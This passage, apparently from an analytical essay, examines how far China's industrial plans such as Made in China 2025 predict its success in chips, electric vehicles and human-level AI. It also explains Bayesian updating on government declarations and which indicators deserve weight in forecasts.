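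The most detailed scorecard comes from Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. They judge that China met most of its main goals for electric vehicles, electrical equipment, medicine, ships and space, and fell short in the other sectors. Some individual results are:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Sell 3 million Chinese electric and hybrid vehicles | 3.5 million in 2021, ahead of schedule |
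| 80% of the home market for such vehicles | About 91% in 2024 |
| Complete a space station by 2020 | Completed in 2022 |
| Half the world market for high-tech ships by 2025 | 48% of orders for petroleum gas carriers, 38% for natural gas carriers |
| 40% of sales of rail equipment abroad by 2025 | 16% between 2020 and 2023 |
| 70% of hospitals' high-value devices from Chinese suppliers | 26% to 52% in 2024, depending on the device |
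| Half of all chips from Chinese suppliers by 2020 | 16.6% |
| Half of all chipmaking equipment from Chinese suppliers by 2020 | 16% in late 2024 |

The overall score of one half depends on judgment. Blaugher and colleagues count shipbuilding as a success, though they rate two of its three goals as "mixed". They do not count rail as one, although China built the 350-kilometre-an-hour trains it had promised and missed only the export target. Chinese rail companies were busy at home, where the high-speed network more than doubled in length.

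Some of the successes also owe little to the plan. Chinese manufacturers already had over 95% of the domestic wind turbine market in 2015, when the planners set a target of 80% for renewable energy equipment. China's share of the world's new ships rose from 5% in 1999 to 36% in 2015, before the plan could have had any effect, and reached 53% in 2024.

*Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, uses broader measures. It assesses whether China has come to depend less on imports and foreign companies, and whether its own companies have become competitive and technologically advanced. China did best at reducing imports, partly by pressing foreign companies to manufacture there. In most of the targeted sectors, however, Chinese companies still trailed foreign ones in revenue, market share and the most advanced technology.

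The two assessments disagree about particular industries because they apply different standards to much the same facts. Boullenois and colleagues list agricultural equipment among China's competitive exports, whereas Blaugher and colleagues call it a disappointment because Chinese farmers still buy foreign high-end machines. Blaugher and colleagues count new drugs as a success because regulators approved enough of them, while Boullenois and colleagues point out that China still depends heavily on foreign companies for biomedicines.

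The assessments are independent of the Chinese government, but their readers are mostly Americans who worry about Chinese competition. The US Chamber of Commerce, which commissioned the Rhodium study, later described its findings more strongly than the study had. According to a preface in Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, outcomes tracked the original ambitions "to a striking degree".

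Meeting a target also does not mean that it was worth the cost. Boullenois and colleagues report that local governments wasted a great deal on duplicate projects and growth in overall productivity stagnated during the decade.

### Electric vehicles and advanced chips

The clearest contrast is between electric vehicles and advanced chips, since China gave both lavish support.

China's government began promoting electric vehicles in 2007, when no company dominated the market. Chinese carmakers were far behind in petrol engines, but this mattered much less for a car with a battery and a motor. Officials supported buyers as well as manufacturers, with tax exemptions and faster registration, and local governments bought electric buses and taxis. From 2015 to 2019, a car also needed a Chinese battery to qualify for subsidies, which gave Chinese battery makers a guaranteed market. The carmaker BYD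 sold about 69,000 electric and hybrid vehicles in 2015 and almost 4.3 million in 2024. Blaugher and colleagues note that so many factories opened that most Chinese companies making electric cars and batteries lose money.

China's chip industry had received more than $150 billion in state-led investment by 2024, about three times what the United States set aside for chipmaking under its CHIPS Act. A few foreign companies already dominated the market, and much of their knowledge was in trade secrets and their engineers' experience. China could not force them to share it by threatening to close its market, because its own exporters needed their chips. Chinese companies have made some advanced chips by pushing older printing machines to their limits, but many of these chips are faulty.

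China's main miss was in 2020, when it supplied a sixth of its own chips instead of the half that the roadmap had projected. American export controls made things harder, but they cannot explain this miss because the country-wide controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment only began in October 2022. A better explanation is that the projection was unrealistic. It was part of a baseline scenario, not a target, and it used growth rates that two chip analysts called "highly optimistic".

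China did much better with older types of chip, which go into cars, appliances and most other electronics. Its share of world capacity for these chips rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. Foreign companies had been willing to build less advanced factories in China, and manufacturers there could compete on price.

### What separated the hits from the misses

The most important difference was probably whether engineers already knew how to reach the goal. In 2015 they knew how to build electric cars, solar panels and space stations, and the task was to build them better or more cheaply. Blaugher and colleagues find that China did well where innovation happens on the factory floor and worse where it depends on basic research, as in new materials. Engineers on the Fifth Generation project knew how to build parallel logic machines, and did build them, but they didn't know how to make a computer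 hold a conversation.

Dependence on foreign inputs mattered nearly as much. China obtained the technology for high-speed trains because foreign companies handed it over in return for contracts. Only three companies make commercial jet engines, and China has had to rely on foreign suppliers for its new airliner.

Electric cars had a market from the start, with the state's help, which gave manufacturers the income and practice to improve. Japan's logic machines never found enough customers to pay for a second and third generation.

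Measurable targets did not predict success. Planners missed their goals for Go and for chips, which were as precise as those for electric cars. The roadmap's goals for drones were vague, yet one Chinese company, DJI, now has almost 70% of the world market. A numerical target makes it possible to tell whether a government has reached its goal, but does not necessarily help the government reach it.

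The effect of high capital requirements is less clear. Boullenois and colleagues find that Chinese companies advanced most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market or had no established leader. Blaugher and colleagues list heavy upfront investment as an obstacle. Both can be right if capital helps only when companies can buy or develop the necessary knowledge. Solar factories fit the finding by Boullenois and colleagues, while advanced chip factories fit the one by Blaugher and colleagues.

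Human-level AI in China has some features of both the hits and the misses:

| | Electric vehicles | Advanced chips | Fifth Generation | Human-level AI in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering route | Known | Known to a few foreign firms | Known for the hardware only | Partly known, if language models lead there |
| Measurable target | Yes | A projection | Yes | No |
| Market | Large and subsidised | Large, but buyers wanted the best chips | Small | Large for existing AI |
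| Dependence on foreign inputs | Low | High | Low | High for chips |

The large market for existing AI is an advantage because companies can earn money from each improvement on the way to human-level AI. The dependence on advanced chips is a serious disadvantage, so China's missed chip target is directly relevant to its chances in AI. The largest unknown is what human-level AI will require. The task is mainly engineering if language models need only more computing power and better training. But if they also need a new kind of learning or memory, success depends on basic research, where China's industrial policy has done worse.

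### How little a few cases can prove

Two programmes are too few to give a base rate for how often state technology targets are met. Counting the ten sectors of Made in China 2025 separately gives a larger sample, but the sectors aren't independent, since the same government supported all of them in the same decade with many of the same policies. Even if they were independent, a success rate of one half would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points.

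The cases are also famous, which makes them unrepresentative. People remember the Fifth Generation because it frightened other countries and then disappointed, and they study Made in China 2025 because it alarmed Washington. The Human Brain Project would add another failure and the American moon landing another success, so picking famous examples can produce almost any success rate. Programmes that ended quietly are easy to overlook. Boullenois and colleagues describe a series of unrealistic Chinese five-year plans between 1978 and 1998 that officials abandoned halfway through.

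Of these programmes, only the Fifth Generation and perhaps the Human Brain Project aimed at something as poorly defined as human-level AI, and both missed their goals. That is a reason for caution about such goals, but two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

### The updating rule

A forecaster can still reason carefully about a declaration by asking how much more likely it would be if the state were going to succeed than if it were going to fail. This is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

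posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the odds before hearing the evidence.

Suppose that a forecaster gives a country a 10% chance of building human-level AI by a certain year. She thinks its government would declare the goal in 90% of the cases where the country succeeds and in 60% of the cases where it fails. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is the same with any others:

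likelihood ratio = 0.9/0.6 = 1.5

posterior odds = 1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6

Odds of 1 to 6 equal a probability of about 14%. The same result is easier to see with 1,000 imaginary futures. The country succeeds in 100 of them, and its government declares the goal in 90 of those. It fails in the other 900, and its government declares the goal in 540 of those. In total, the government declares the goal in 630 futures, and the country succeeds in 90 of them, or about 14%.

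The declaration adds only four percentage points to the forecaster's estimate because governments often announce goals they do not reach. The absence of a declaration would have changed her estimate more, lowering it to about 3%, because the country succeeds in only 10 of the 370 futures without one. This holds only if successful countries nearly always announce their goals, but China came to dominate drones without announcing that goal.

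An action is stronger evidence of success if countries that fail rarely take it. Suppose a government reserves its best chips for one research team in 60% of cases where the country succeeds but only 20% of cases where it fails. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a forecaster who again started from 10% would reach odds of 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, or a probability of 25%.

For China's actual clause, the likelihood ratio is probably below 1.5. A government with little hope of reaching human-level AI could easily have promised to "explore" paths to it, since the promise requires nothing of it. With a ratio of 1.2, an estimate of 10% would rise to about 12%.

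The historical record is not enough to find the ratio either. Japan and China both declared their goals, so their records show only how often declared goals succeed. Finding the ratio also requires knowing how often countries succeeded or failed without declaring a goal. The success rate for declared goals can still serve as a starting estimate, but it already includes the effect of the declaration, so a forecaster who starts from it should not update on the declaration again.

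### Counting the same evidence once

Chinese plans come in layers. After a national plan appears, ministries and provinces publish their own, often in the same words. A forecaster who treated three such documents as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times:

1/9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.375

That is a probability of 27%, almost double the correct figure. If provinces copy the national plan whether or not the country will succeed, their documents add no evidence and the estimate should stay at 14%.

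When new evidence partly overlaps with what a forecaster already knows, the forecaster should estimate how much more likely that evidence would be under success than under failure, given that knowledge. Suppose the government declares its goal and then reserves chips for one team. If the reservation is still three times as likely under success once the declaration is taken into account, the odds of success rise from 1/6 to 1/2, a probability of 33%. But the reservation may partly be evidence that officials are interested in general AI, which the declaration already showed. If that overlap lowers the ratio from 3 to 2, the probability rises only to 25%.

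Repeated claims by scientists, companies and journalists are also easy to mistake for independent evidence. A professor's speech, a clause that echoes it and a newspaper article about the clause may all come from one person's opinion.

### A goal can also change the outcome

A declared goal can be evidence about the chance of success, but it can also raise or lower that chance by directing money and people to the problem or by provoking other countries. These effects are separate, so a clause that only describes research already under way may be good evidence without changing anything. A large new budget may improve the odds even if it provides no evidence about how hard the problem is.

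Made in China 2025 did increase investment. Boullenois and colleagues report that investment through government guidance funds, which put public money into companies, rose more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020. The plan probably deserves some credit for electric vehicles, though support for them had begun eight years earlier. The Fifth Generation's most lasting benefit may have been the engineers it trained. The New York Times reported that it had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, in advanced computer science. Many of them must have come from outside the institute, which had a small staff.

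Rivals can react more strongly than the country that made the announcement. Creative Computing (1984), an American magazine, described the Japanese machines as if they would soon "learn, associate, make inferences, make decisions". American computer companies formed a joint research consortium in Texas. The US Defense Department began the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose plans included tanks that could steer themselves, and spent about $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, more than twice what Japan spent on the project. Britain launched the Alvey Programme in 1984, and the European Community launched ESPRIT the same year, partly to keep up with Japan and the United States.

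The reaction to Made in China 2025 was more hostile. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, citing industries in the plan, and began tightening its rules on exports and investment. Chinese officials stopped using the plan's name that year but continued the policies. By publicizing its ambitions, China may have encouraged the restrictions that now hold back its chipmakers and AI companies.

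Officials who have learned that ambitious targets provoke Washington have a reason to write modest ones, so the cautious wording on general AI in later documents might understate their interest, though it might equally be accurate. The wording is therefore weaker evidence of their interest than it would have been in 2015.

A forecaster who already expects heavy spending on Chinese chips and data centres should not raise the estimate again when a plan announces that spending, because that would count the same money twice.

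### How forecasts treat China

Most published forecasts of human-level AI, including those from Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts, give a date for its arrival anywhere in the world, without specifying who will build it. A declared Chinese goal can affect these dates only if it speeds up progress somewhere.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives China a much larger part. In the scenario, a Chinese company is about six months behind the leading American one because it lacks chips. In mid-2026 the Chinese government decides to concentrate computing power and researchers in a single project, and in early 2027 Chinese spies steal the leading American model. The government matters in this story because it controls chips and spies, and its published plans play little part.

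The six-month gap has been about right so far. There is no public sign that China has concentrated its chips as the scenario describes. A scenario describes one path among many, so one wrong detail does not discredit it. But readers who remember the story vividly may overestimate how likely such a project is.

A simple model shows what an estimate of China's chances of being first depends on. Suppose that Chinese laboratories will on average be six months behind when human-level AI arrives, but that the actual gap could be larger or smaller and follows a bell curve. China is first if the gap falls below zero:

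| Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that China is first |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% |
| 6 months | 16% |
| 12 months | 31% |

The standard deviation measures how far the gap typically differs from its average. Lin Junyang's estimate of a 20% chance that a Chinese company will take the lead would correspond to a standard deviation of about seven months. On Epoch AI's index, the gap has varied since 2023 but never closed, so a low standard deviation fits the recent past. Assuming a higher one requires a reason to expect larger swings, such as a new method that needs fewer chips or a sudden change in export controls.

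China's declared goals should have less effect on a forecast of when it will reach human-level AI. If the Metaculus median of October 2032 is right for the first such system anywhere, and Chinese laboratories stay six months behind, they would get there around April 2033. Forecasters disagree by fifteen years or more about when the first system will arrive, so a better estimate of that date would improve a forecast about China far more than a closer reading of its plans.

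### Two opposite mistakes

Someone who believed the Japanese plan in 1984 would have expected Japan to produce talking computers by 1990. Japan did carry out part of the plan by spending the money and building the parallel machines. The mistake was to assume that a serious effort with a detailed schedule must have a solution to the central problem.

Dismissing a plan as propaganda can be just as serious a mistake. In 2015, when BYD was selling fewer than 70,000 electric vehicles, a foreign carmaker might have dismissed China's target of three million. Six years later China had passed it. Even when China missed a target, it made gains that mattered to competitors. It fell far short of supplying half of its own chips, but foreign manufacturers of older chips still face a rival with a third of the world's capacity.

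Both mistakes come from treating a plan as a prediction that is either true or false. Chinese plans have been a good guide to where money will go, a fairly good guide to the direction of progress, and a poor guide to dates. The same is probably true of the "AI Plus" programme, which Arcesati notes also aims to have AI devices and agents throughout the economy by 2035.

Chinese laboratories have announced ambitions for general AI so often that another announcement adds little information. Hannas and colleagues record that in 2017 a national engineering laboratory led by Baidu promised a research platform for general AI. In 2021 Alibaba's research academy said it wanted its new model to become the world's leading AGI. An outsider who raised the odds of success after each such statement would soon have become much too confident.

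### Evidence that deserves more weight

The best indicators are expensive to fake and would look different if China were going to fail. Several are already available:

| Indicator | Why it is informative | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chipmaking equipment from Chinese suppliers | It limits how many advanced chips China can make without foreign help | 16% in late 2024 |
| Large clusters reserved for general AI | The chips could otherwise serve paying customers | Officials are still assessing whether to build ultra-large clusters |
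| Results on tests that developers cannot see | Laboratories cannot prepare for the questions | A lag of roughly six to eight months |
| New abilities that appear first in China | A laboratory cannot copy what nobody else has done | Chinese models have trailed on Epoch AI's index since 2023 |
| A named programme with a budget and a test of success | Officials can be held to it | None for general AI |

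Among new abilities, continual learning would be especially strong evidence. If a Chinese model learned a new job over several months without retraining, that should change a forecast more than any clause in a state plan. Independent testers would have to confirm the result, because developers have an incentive to exaggerate it.

Counts of papers, institutes and robots deserve less weight, because they measure effort more than results. In the study that described their monitoring system, Hannas and colleagues acknowledged that no metrics existed for progress towards advanced AI. Arcesati argues that rising output per worker would be a better sign that AI is helping Chinese industry than the number of robots in its factories. A laboratory's spending on computing power is likewise less informative than what its models can do.

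These indicators overlap too. More chips allow larger training runs, which usually produce better test results, so a forecaster who raised the odds separately for each would count one advance three times. A safer approach is to start from how far the best Chinese models trail on private tests, then use chip supply only to judge whether that gap is likely to grow or shrink.
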